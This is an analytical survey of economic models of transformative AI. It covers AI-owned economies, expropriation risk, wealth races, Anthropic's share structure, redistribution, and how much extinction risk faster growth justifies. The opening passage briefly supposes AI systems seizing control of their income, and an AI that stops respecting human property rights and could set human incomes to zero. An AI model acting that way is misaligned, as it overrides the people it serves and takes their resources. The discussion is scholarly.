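Growth can also leave people behind without killing them. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems keep the income they earn. Their makers might let them do this to stay competitive, or the systems might take control of the income themselves. The AI systems buy machines and respect human property, and the human and AI economies grow side by side.

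Suppose people own 99 percent of the machines at first and AI systems own the rest. The human-owned part of the economy grows at 2 percent a year and the AI-owned part at 20 percent. The AI systems own half of everything after about 25 years and 90 percent after 38. World output growth rises from about 2 percent to more than 18 percent, but human incomes grow at 2 percent throughout. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality among people could fall, because people would no longer own the fast-growing part of the economy.

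The same arithmetic applies to a country whose AI belongs to foreigners, because its residents receive the same income whether the returns go abroad or to the machines. But foreign owners can't easily take the rest of the country's property. Two economies that compete for energy, land and minerals might come into conflict, and an AI that stopped respecting human property rights could set people's incomes at any level, including zero.

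### Theft, seizure and expropriation

People can capture AI in several ways, which differ in what they leave the owner. A thief who copies the file containing an AI model leaves the original working. The owner is no longer the only seller, and the thief may remove the safeguards, but the thief can't earn much from the copy without many computers. In the hardware-software model, most income eventually goes to computers and robots, which nobody can copy for free. An armed group or a government that seizes a data centre leaves its owner with nothing.

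A state can also take part of the returns without seizing the machines, through a special tax or a forced sale of shares. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997) treats private theft, unexpected taxes, confiscation and capricious courts as one risk, because each can deprive investors of their earnings.

In their model, an owner has a probability π of losing everything each year. At a discount rate r, the owner therefore multiplies income due next year by

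(1 − π)/(1 + r).

With r at 8 percent and a 5 percent annual risk of seizure, the multiplier is 0.88, as if the discount rate were 13.7 percent. Half the present value of a steady income then comes from the first five and a half years, instead of the first nine. A payment of $100 due in twenty years is worth $8 today instead of $21.

A shorter horizon can speed up the use of an asset or slow it down. Suppose an oil company can sell a quantity of oil for $100 today or $112 next year. Without a risk of seizure, the later sale is worth $104 today, so the company leaves the oil in the ground. With a 5 percent risk of seizure each year, the later sale is worth $98.50, so the company pumps now. Suppose the company also needs new equipment that costs $100 and earns $28 a year for five years. Those earnings are worth $112 today without the risk and only $97 with it. The risk therefore leads the company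 to pump sooner what its old equipment can reach, but not to buy the equipment that would let it pump more later.

Bohn and Deacon tested this with data on politics, investment and natural resources across countries. They built an index of ownership security from the type of government and the frequency of events such as revolutions and assassinations. Differences in the index went with large differences in behaviour:

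- When the index was one standard deviation higher, investment was 4.3 percentage points of output higher.
- Riskier countries lost more forest, as expected of an asset that people can use up with little equipment.
- Oil production was about 25 percent higher for each standard deviation of extra security, which suggests that the need for expensive equipment outweighed the urge to pump quickly.

Bohn and Deacon (2000) published the work under the same title in the *American Economic Review*. The evidence comes mainly from comparing countries. When Bohn and Deacon allowed for fixed differences between countries, the index no longer had a significant effect on oil drilling or production, so some other feature of stable countries could explain part of the pattern. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, where security was low and changed often, oil production rose when risk rose.

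AI resembles oil more than forests, because data centres and chip factories cost a great deal before they earn anything. A threat of seizure should therefore slow their construction. It could also push an AI company to sell as much as possible from its existing chips and to cut safety research that would pay off only later. Short-lived assets lose the least value. At a 5 percent risk, the five-year equipment in the example loses 13 percent of its value, while an asset that pays a steady income forever loses 42 percent. If investors feared nationalisation, they might keep buying chips, which wear out quickly, but hesitate to fund power stations.

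### When wealth decides who gets the machines

Ordinary people can lose the returns from growth without anyone stealing them. If AI replaces workers, the income that used to be wages goes to whoever controls the AI, and the wealthy are in the best position to control it. People who expect this have a reason to build up wealth before it happens.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models that race. In the model, transformative AI arrives at an unknown date, raises productivity growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, and replaces all human workers with the same amount of AI labour. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth at that moment relative to the average, raised to a power λ. If λ is 0, everyone receives an equal share. If λ is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer receives 10 percent more AI labour, and higher values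 favour the rich more strongly. Maresca uses two forecasts of the arrival date, one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and an earlier one from the prediction site Metaculus. The interest rates below are for the first year.

| How AI labour is shared | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (λ = 0) | 3.1 percent | 3.1 percent | 7.2 percent | 5.7 percent |
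| In proportion to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.9 percent | 16.3 percent | 12.2 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Strongly towards the rich (λ = 4) | 10.9 percent | 18.5 percent | 13.3 percent | 15.4 percent |

One-year interest rates rise by 7 to 15 percentage points because owning capital now brings both income and a claim to AI labour later. Only capital counts towards that claim, so people who lend their money instead of buying capital expect a smaller share of AI labour and want a higher interest rate to compensate. Households also keep accumulating capital as its productive return falls, because it gives them the chance of a larger share.

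But the households in the model start out equally rich and make the same choices, so they all consume less and end up with the same share of AI labour as before. They would all be better off if they could agree not to race.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Households in the model save around 80 percent of output at first, which Maresca calls extreme and attributes partly to real-world frictions missing from the model. They discount future utility by only 1 percent a year, so a permanent share of AI labour is worth a lot to them even if AI probably won't arrive soon. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour. If owners could build more of it, as with any compounding asset, they would have less reason to compete for the first allocation.

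Maresca's model also assumes that wealth is safe. Fear of missing out on AI makes households save more, whereas Bohn and Deacon's investors hold back because building more gives them more to lose. If people expected governments to confiscate large fortunes when AI arrived, the race to save would weaken and could reverse. Which fear is stronger probably depends on whether people expect the political system to protect owners. Shares in AI companies may still appeal to workers as insurance against losing their wages, which would affect share prices.

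### Income without control at Anthropic

Owning part of an AI company doesn't necessarily bring a say in what it does. The plan for Anthropic's public share sale creates five classes of shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Class A, the one on offer to the public, has one vote per share and a claim on the company's profits. The shares that carry control have no economic rights at all:

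- A single Class F share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, all Class A shareholders together have the other 49.9 percent of general votes, so they can't outvote the founders. The founders do share in the profits, since each holds more than 240 million Class A shares, including some options.

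The structure makes some kinds of capture harder. A hostile buyer can't gain control by buying shares. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, after most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which also obstructs a takeover. If the trust's share passed to someone with other aims, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The tradeoff is that investors depend on the judgement of a few people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning in the filing that decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

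With a discount rate of 8 percent, growth of 5 percent and a hazard of 2 percent, the earlier formula values the shares at 20 times income. If the board gave away a tenth of the income every year, the shares would be worth 18 times the original income. If it instead slowed growth by one percentage point for safety, they would be worth 16.7 times. Slowing growth would therefore cost shareholders more than the donations, but it might still benefit them personally if it lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill them.

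These investors can read the terms and pay less for the shares, so they are not being expropriated. The public outside the company has no such choice, and neither the shareholders' votes nor the founders' represent it. The company's main product is also software, so if income moves to the owners of computers, as in the hardware-software model, public shareholders could keep all their rights and still miss much of the boom.

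### What redistribution could restore

If people keep control of government, they can redirect income from machines even when they no longer control the machines. In the economy of self-copying machines where workers and machines each produce half of output at the start, output is 23 times as large after twenty years, but a worker who owns nothing still earns the same wage. A 20 percent tax on income from machines, introduced then and shared equally, would add about nine times that wage. If the tax applied from the beginning and people saved none of the payments, growth would slow from 15 percent to about 11, and the payment after twenty years would be nearly five times the wage.

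Such a tax has to fall on the input that earns the income. Growiec and colleagues compare policies on this basis. A tax on AI services, such as a charge per token (the small unit of text that AI companies bill for), could reduce inequality early on, when a few companies earn most of the profits. It would stop working as software became abundant and its share of income fell towards zero. A tax on computers, robots and other capital keeps working because these eventually earn nearly all income. Taxes on land and energy are hard to avoid, but natural resources earn only a small share of income today. A consumption tax discourages investment less, but it could fail under full automation if AI used much of the output for something other than human consumption.

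Other policies spread ownership. Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in companies or a public fund, instead of the cash that universal basic income provides. American wealth is much more unequal than income. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for maximum inequality. When machines earn almost everything, income will be about as unequal as ownership of the machines. A capital stake grows with the economy automatically, while a cash payment needs a rule that ties it to income from capital, and owners would lobby against that rule. If people could sell their stakes, ownership would become concentrated again, so the policy would have to prevent sales. A public fund that held 20 percent of the machines would also have to reinvest about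 a fifth of its income to keep its share.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a middle option in which governments would cap the production of computers and robots, sell tradable permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a citizen's dividend. Ownership would stay concentrated, but builders would have to pay before building, which is harder to evade than a tax on profits. All of these policies work better if countries cooperate, because owners can move capital abroad.

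Other researchers would change the policy as automation advances. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reports Thümmel's finding that governments should subsidise robots while automation is new and tax them once they become cheap and inequality widens. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which a robot tax is useful only during the transition, while displaced workers are still in the labour market.

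Transfers restore income more easily than power. Someone with a basic capital stake and no vote would, like a Class A shareholder, have a right to income only as long as the people in control honoured it. If an AI or a small group stopped honouring it, no tax law would help. Growiec and colleagues limit their analysis to worlds where people have avoided an AI takeover. Workers are better placed to secure a share while they still earn half of national income, because they can strike and their taxes pay for the state. By the time they earn 2 percent, owners would no longer need them.

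## How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Even if people kept control of AI and shared its returns fairly, they would still have to decide how much danger to accept for faster growth. For an owner who cares only about money, reducing the hazard rate by one percentage point is worth the same as raising the growth rate by one percentage point. The two are no longer equal in value when the hazard is the chance that everyone dies, because utility rises slowly with income and drops to zero at death.

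*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) is the published version of the paper with the hypothetical hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year. It uses two models to find how much growth would justify a risk of extinction. In the first, the risk builds up for as long as the AI runs. In the second, society takes the risk only once.

### The price of a point of hazard

In the first model, society chooses to run a powerful AI for T years. Each year adds growth g and carries a chance δ of extinction. To keep the sums simple, Jones lets all the growth and danger arrive at once, with no growth afterwards. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT), and the survivors consume c₀·e^(gT) a year from then on. With N people and a rate of impatience ρ, expected welfare is

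e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀·e^(gT)).

One more year of running the AI costs δ·u(c) in expected utility per person and adds g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of an extra unit of consumption. Both are multiplied by N/ρ, which cancels. Society should therefore continue as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, which is about 6 for an average American today. To be worth starting, an AI therefore has to add about 6 percentage points of annual growth for each percentage point of annual extinction hazard, or about 12 points at a hazard of 2 percent a year.

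With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, society should stop when v(c) reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures risk aversion. At γ = 1 (log utility), v(c) rises by only 0.69 each time consumption doubles, so it takes nearly six doublings to get from today's value of 6 to 10. At γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, with today's consumption set to 1, so consumption needs to rise by only 57 percent. The rows for γ = 1, 2 and 3 are Jones's results, and the other two follow from the same rule.

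| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 percent |
| 1.25 | 13.5 | 3.8 | 13 percent |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 8 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2 percent |

If the hazard is 2 percent a year, the best choice in every row is not to start. With log utility, the answer is very sensitive to the hazard. Society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction when the hazard is 1 percent, about 10 percent when it is 1.5, and none at all above 1.7. Nobody can measure the hazard of an advanced AI to within half a point, so the model offers little practical guidance to anyone with log utility.

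The risk worth taking depends less on the growth rate when curvature (γ) is higher. If AI delivered 30 percent growth instead of 10, with the hazard still at 1 percent a year, the best choice at γ = 1 would be to run it for 80 years, at a 55 percent risk of extinction. At γ = 2 the best run would be five years, and the risk would rise only from 4.4 percent to 4.8. People would reach a higher income in about the same time.

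Rich and poor people would also disagree about whether the same AI is worth the risk. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v(c) of 2.5 and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v(c) of 13 and would refuse even a 1 percent annual hazard for the same growth.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

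Jones's first model overstates the benefit of AI because it assumes no growth without it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, assumes 2 percent growth whenever the AI is off and has the risk arise year by year. In the case closest to log utility (γ = 1.01, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual hazard), these changes cut the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk society should accept from 31 percent to 14 percent.

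The drop occurs because the AI now adds only 8 points of growth to what people would have had, and because extinction destroys a future that would have been richer than today. At γ = 2, the same change removes the case for starting at all unless the discount rate is above 7 percent. Houlden found that the change matters less when AI growth is very fast, since 2 percent is then small in comparison.

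### A single gamble

Jones's second model has a different choice. Society either adopts AI for good or never does, and the whole danger comes at the moment of adoption. Afterwards consumption grows at the new rate for ever. An imaginary social planner, who adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, should adopt AI if

(1 − risk) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI.

The planner discounts each future year at an effective rate r, which equals impatience minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Births and deaths enter because the planner counts people, and more of them will be alive later if births exceed deaths. Jones sets impatience minus births at 1 percent and deaths at 1 percent, so r is 2 percent. At γ = 2, with today's consumption set to 1, total welfare per person alive today is

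7/r − 1/(r + g).

Without AI, at 2 percent growth, this is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, at 10 percent growth, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The largest extinction risk worth taking is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

A singularity with infinite consumption from the first day would raise welfare to 350, which raises the acceptable risk to only 7.1 percent. This is because, at γ = 2, the ordinary future of an average American already has 93 percent of the welfare that unlimited wealth could provide.

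The table gives the largest acceptable risk in each case. The rows for 1.25 and 1.5 again use Jones's formula with his other assumptions.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Singularity | 10 percent growth and half the mortality | Singularity and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent | 95 percent |
| 1.25 | 17 percent | 32 percent | 40 percent | 49 percent |
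| 1.5 | 10 percent | 17 percent | 34 percent | 38 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent | 27 percent |

At γ = 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values above 1. Utility does have a ceiling at γ = 1.25, the value that Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain, but the planner would still accept a 17 percent risk of extinction for 10 percent growth.

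### Longer lives as an offset

The last two columns of the table assume that AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Halving mortality raises the acceptable risk far more than faster growth does. At γ = 2, it would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent. Raising growth to 10 percent as well adds only three percentage points.

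Extra consumption is worth little to a person who already has plenty, but a second century of life at the same standard of living is worth about as much as the first, apart from discounting. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as in the same units, since both are chances of dying. As *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises the result, explosive growth outweighs extinction risk only if people have near-log utility or expect to live much longer.

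However, Jones's result assumes that birth rates don't fall as people live longer. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive, so lower mortality raises welfare by making the population larger. If birth rates fell enough that the population grew no faster than before, r would stay at 2 percent, and the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would fall from 29 percent back to 4.9 percent. For this planner, then, lower mortality justifies accepting more risk only to the extent that a larger population is valuable.

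*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) counts only people alive now, who have a direct interest in living longer. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk that everyone dies is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

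The break-even risk depends heavily on how many years of life the AI adds and how much people value distant years relative to near ones. If the AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. With Bostrom's original 1,400 years and a discount rate of 3 percent, it would be 44 percent. Many people would also refuse a 50-50 gamble between doubling their remaining life and dying today, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom accounts for this in later versions of the model and finds that people should then wait somewhat longer before launching.

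Bostrom uses these calculations to reject the comparison between superintelligence and Russian roulette. A player who refuses to pull the trigger survives, but everyone alive today will eventually die without better medicine. He instead compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. This comparison fits living people who would accept the risk, but not those who would refuse it and have to bear it anyway, or people not yet born, whom Bostrom leaves for later work.

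### Counting future people

A planner who cares more about future generations uses a lower discount rate and, without medical gains, accepts less extinction risk. Suppose the discount rate r in Jones's model falls from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, so that the future is worth 182 years of today's utility instead of 50. At γ = 2, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as r does. Ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway, so a singularity only makes them rich sooner, which matters less to a patient planner.

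If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk in Jones's example rises to 91 percent, even at γ = 3. The rate r is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the future with AI counts for as much as 2,000 years of today's utility.

Jones tests whether this result comes from permanently faster population growth by modeling a world where the same number of people are born every year. If AI doubles their lifespan, the population eventually doubles and then stays constant. A planner who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction in exchange for the larger population. This is less extreme than 91 percent, but it still depends on the planet supporting twice as many people. If it can't, the planner would again be weighing only growth, and should accept almost no risk.

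Two people who agree that future generations matter may still reach opposite conclusions about whether faster growth is worth the extinction risk, because one expects AI to bring longer lives and more people, and the other expects only more consumption.

### Much lower limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question about an AI that takes over the economy, and reach a far more cautious answer. Their main case in *The Economics of p(doom)* has γ = 1.5, a 3 percent discount rate, 1.75 percent growth without a takeover and 30 percent with one. They find that a planner should accept:

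- an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent
- certain extinction, only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover
- a risk of extinction 50 years after the takeover of at most about 1.2 percent, if there is also a 0.003 percent risk at the start
- a hazard that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, never

Discounting makes the third limit higher than the first. At 3 percent a year, a loss 50 years away counts 22 percent as much as the same loss today.

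Jones's formula gives 10 percent at γ = 1.5 with slower AI growth, about 37 times Growiec and Prettner's limit for an immediate risk. Most of the gap comes from the higher value Growiec and Prettner place on life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and set utility to zero at that minimum. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, as if an average American could survive on about a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's $40,000 a year. At γ = 2 it is worth nearly $2 billion. Evidence on what Americans pay to avoid small risks suggests that a year of life is worth about $250,000.

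The table keeps their growth and discount rates and changes only the value of a year of life.

| γ | Value of a year of life implied by their results, in years of consumption | Acceptable immediate risk in their results | Acceptable immediate risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45 percent | 59 percent |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28 percent | 16 percent |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001 percent | 8 percent |

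With the American value of life, the limit at γ = 1.5 rises to 16 percent, within the 10 to 25 percent range that Growiec and Prettner report for the risk estimates of some AI company leaders. The limit would be about 10 percent if growth without a takeover were 5 percent instead of 1.75. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that a planner should avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe therefore depends less on bounded utility than on a very high value of life. One could defend a value above $250,000, because people may demand much more to accept a large risk than a small one, but a figure in the billions would need separate evidence.

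Growiec and Prettner also say that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, but their figures support this only where utility is unbounded. At γ = 1, where it is unbounded, cutting the discount rate from 3 percent to 0.2 percent raises the highest acceptable risk from 45 percent to 88 percent. At γ = 1.5, where utility is bounded, the same cut lowers it from 0.28 percent to 0.08 percent, as Jones's model would predict.

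### What people would pay to remove the risk

Society might pay to make a dangerous AI safe instead of refusing it. Growiec and Prettner calculate the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to have the growth without the extinction risk. They use γ = 1, because at higher values people would either reject the AI or give up nearly everything. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, people would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, and 92 percent to avoid certain extinction in 100 years.

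These shares are less extreme than they sound because they are taken from rapidly growing consumption. Someone who gives up 87.5 percent has an eighth of the consumption they would otherwise have had, but at 30 percent growth they return to today's level after seven years. The first years would be hard, since an average American would live on about $5,000 a year.

Even when the risk is far smaller, Growiec and Prettner estimate that people would give up about 25 percent of consumption to remove a 1 percent risk at the takeover and another 1 percent risk fifty years later. The figure is at least 12 percent under every growth and discount rate they try. Jones separately estimates that it is worthwhile to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on averting catastrophic risk from AI, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*. The two figures measure different things. Growiec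 and Prettner estimate the value of removing the risk entirely, whereas a government also has to consider how much each extra dollar reduces the risk.

### Which curvature is right

Most of the answers so far depend on γ, which economists estimate from choices people make with today's goods. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell doubts that such estimates apply to long-run growth. He imagines a society, named after the medieval Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility levels off as people get more horses and conclude that unlimited wealth is worth little, but they would have left out everything people have invented since.

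Trammell argues that standard models understate the welfare gains from growth because they ignore new products, and that they overstate how far richer people will turn away from consumption to other goods. On this view, the value of extra consumption can fall steeply within any one year even if people gain a lot from growth over centuries. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) reproduces the abstract of his paper.

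Houlden suggests representing new products by letting the ceiling on utility rise over time. In Jones's second model, if AI led to products that raised the ceiling by 10 percent, from 7 to 7.7 at γ = 2, the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 percent to about 14 percent. A higher ceiling has a similar effect to a longer life, because it improves every future year however rich people already are.

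But no one knows how much new products would raise the limit on utility, or how many of them would arrive without AI. Some of the clearest improvements in life over the past thousand years are medicines, which the model already counts if mortality falls. Trammell's argument is a reason to distrust the very low limits at γ = 2 or 3, but it doesn't establish that utility is unbounded.

The acceptable risk also depends on whose preferences count. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company chiefs to make the decision, and think such people are unusually willing to take risks. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even higher risks. Someone with γ = 1 deciding for people with γ = 2 could accept a 35 percent risk when those people would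 accept no more than 5 percent.

### One gamble or several

Jones's second model has one gamble, but society may face a new one with each more powerful AI. A 5 percent risk at each of ten steps leaves a 60 percent chance of surviving them all. A planner with γ = 2 wouldn't take such a series of risks, because each success leaves less to gain. Once growth is 10 percent, the largest risk the planner would accept to move on to a singularity is 2.4 percent, and ten years later it is 0.9 percent. The limits for two successive steps also combine to equal the limit for taking both at once, so splitting a gamble into stages doesn't justify more total risk.

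This protection disappears when welfare has no ceiling. Houlden points out that a planner who maximises expected welfare would accept a fifty-fifty bet between extinction and slightly more than doubling total welfare, every time it was offered. After ten such bets, the chance that anyone survived would be 1 in 1,024. Most people would regard this as a reason to distrust the rule.

The danger may also be permanent. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent but creates a constant extinction hazard. With γ = 2 and Jones's other assumptions, the largest acceptable hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. A planner who would accept a 4.9 percent risk on the first day should therefore reject a risk of about 0.25 percent every year, even though it is twenty times smaller in the first year.

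### Is extinction worse than everyone's death?

In Jones's models, a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain this difference in *The Paradox of Doom*. A selfish person who faces a death rate m and an extinction hazard M discounts the future at about m + M and has no reason to distinguish the two risks. A parent who values their descendants' lives as much as their own discounts at about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. In a stable population b equals m, so births offset ordinary deaths but not extinction, and the parent discounts at about M.

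This leads to the paradox in the title. People who recognise a higher risk of extinction should discount the future more, which makes investing in preventing extinction less attractive. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the same researchers, takes a similar step for people who fear extinction more than its probability justifies, arguing that the extra weight would add to the discount rate. That doesn't represent what such people want. In Jones's second model without medical gains, for example, a higher discount rate makes an immediate gamble more acceptable.

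A more direct method is to give extinction a negative value. If the planner counts extinction as twice as bad as losing the future people would have had without AI, the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth at γ = 2 falls from 4.9 percent to 2.5 percent. The result depends heavily on how bad the planner considers extinction, and there is no evidence to show whether twice is the right multiple.

### Waiting for a safer AI

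Neither of Jones's models includes the option of waiting for AI to become safer or spending money to make it safer. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further, and only then apply the limits on acceptable risk. For example, if the acceptable risk is 5 percent and the actual risk is 3 percent, adopting AI at once could still be a mistake, because a short delay might bring the risk down to 1 percent.

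Houlden tested a six-month pause on an AI that delivers 30 percent growth, assuming the pause lowered the AI's yearly hazard from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare only when utility was close to logarithmic and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9 percent. The largest gain was 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and the losses in the other cases were around 0.4 percent.

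Houlden then let the hazard keep falling by 10 or 20 percent a year throughout the pause and searched for the best pause length. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years in some cases, but none at the higher values of γ. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction because the program had stopped at local optima, which are better than nearby choices but not the best overall. New code did find pauses worth making.

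With γ = 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a hazard that falls at 20 percent a year, Houlden's equations give a best pause of about 11 years. Society would then run the AI for about nine years, with a total extinction risk of 1 percent, and end up with 18 times today's consumption. If it started immediately, it would stop after two and a half years, having doubled consumption at a 2.4 percent risk of extinction. The pause makes people safer and eventually much richer, because a lower hazard lets them run the AI for longer.

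The result depends on the hazard falling during the pause. As Houlden points out, a pause has no effect on the risk without investment in safety research. Gan notes that no one has measured how much a month of that research reduces the hazard.

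## Whether faster growth and safety spending lower total risk

In Jones's models of AI and extinction, a society that switches off the AI is perfectly safe. In reality, nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer viruses would still exist. The online essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* therefore describes the choice between progress and standing still as a trade-off between the risks of each.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. Almost all of the danger comes from technology, and they use a model to examine whether developing technology faster increases the total risk.

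### Passing through danger faster

Under pure state risk, the yearly hazard of extinction depends only on the level of technology, A. Humanity's chance of never going extinct is e^(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all future time. This chance is above zero only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough for X to be finite.

The same total can be added up over technology levels instead of years:

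X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

where δ(A) is the hazard at level A and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances through that level. Speed is in the denominator, so faster progress means less danger at every level.

Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year for the next hundred years of progress and is safe after that. The total risk is about 18 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last fifty years and the total risk would be about 10 percent. If progress stopped, the annual risk would stay at 0.2 percent indefinitely, and the total risk would reach 50 percent after about 350 years and keep rising. Returning to older technology would not help for long either because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, a world returned to the technology of 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

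If the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually at any speed of progress, but faster progress can bring it forward, perhaps by centuries. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could therefore want slower progress even in this model.

### Why richer societies may become safer

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that safety is a luxury. They add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the danger:

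consumption = A·x

hazard = δ̄·A^α·x^β

Here A is the most that people could consume, x is the fraction they do consume, and δ̄ scales the hazard. Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so people could always lower the hazard by holding their consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Safety spending has diminishing returns because β is also above 1.

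While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Later, people have more to lose and need the next unit of consumption less, so the planner starts to cut x and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution rises early in economic growth and falls once people can afford to clean it up.

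Whether it falls quickly enough depends on risk aversion, γ. In the long run the hazard declines at a rate of

g·(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. This is positive only if γ is above 1, which is the condition for long-run survival in this model. At γ = 1 the hazard still falls, but too slowly for its total to be finite. Below 1, extra consumption stays so attractive that the planner accepts a constant hazard for ever.

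Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration uses γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, a 2 percent discount rate and 2 percent growth. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at roughly 0.18 percent in about 25 years, and then falls, eventually by only 0.4 percent of its level each year. The chance of surviving from today on is about 65 percent, and around nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. They chose some of these values to make the illustration clear, so the 65 percent is not a forecast.

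A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, but a permanent change in growth matters much more. Doubling the growth rate halves the time spent at each level of technology. It also makes the planner more careful, because the future is then more valuable. The formula for X therefore gives the limits below.

| Growth of technology | Chance of long-run survival |
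|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 percent a year | at most 42 percent |
| 2 percent a year | 65 percent |
| 4 percent a year | at least 81 percent |
| 10 percent a year | at least 92 percent |

Under these assumptions, growth and safety don't conflict, unlike in Jones's models, where each extra year of rapid growth added to the risk of extinction.

### When speed itself is dangerous

The result changes with transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this risk by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly danger responds to speed. If ζ is 1, an experiment is equally risky whether people run it this year or next, so speed has no direct effect on total risk. Jones's AI models implicitly assume this. If ζ is above 1, running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, so faster progress raises total risk unless policy offsets it.

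In theory, policy could lower total risk when growth speeds up. Suppose ζ is 2, with γ and β as before, and progress briefly doubles in speed after the planner has started paying for safety. If the planner did not respond, the yearly hazard would quadruple but last half as long, doubling the total danger over that stretch. If the planner responded by cutting x, the yearly hazard would rise by only 32 percent, and the total danger over the stretch would fall by a third. But people would have to cut their consumption by 43 percent while progress was faster, and it is hard to imagine a government imposing that.

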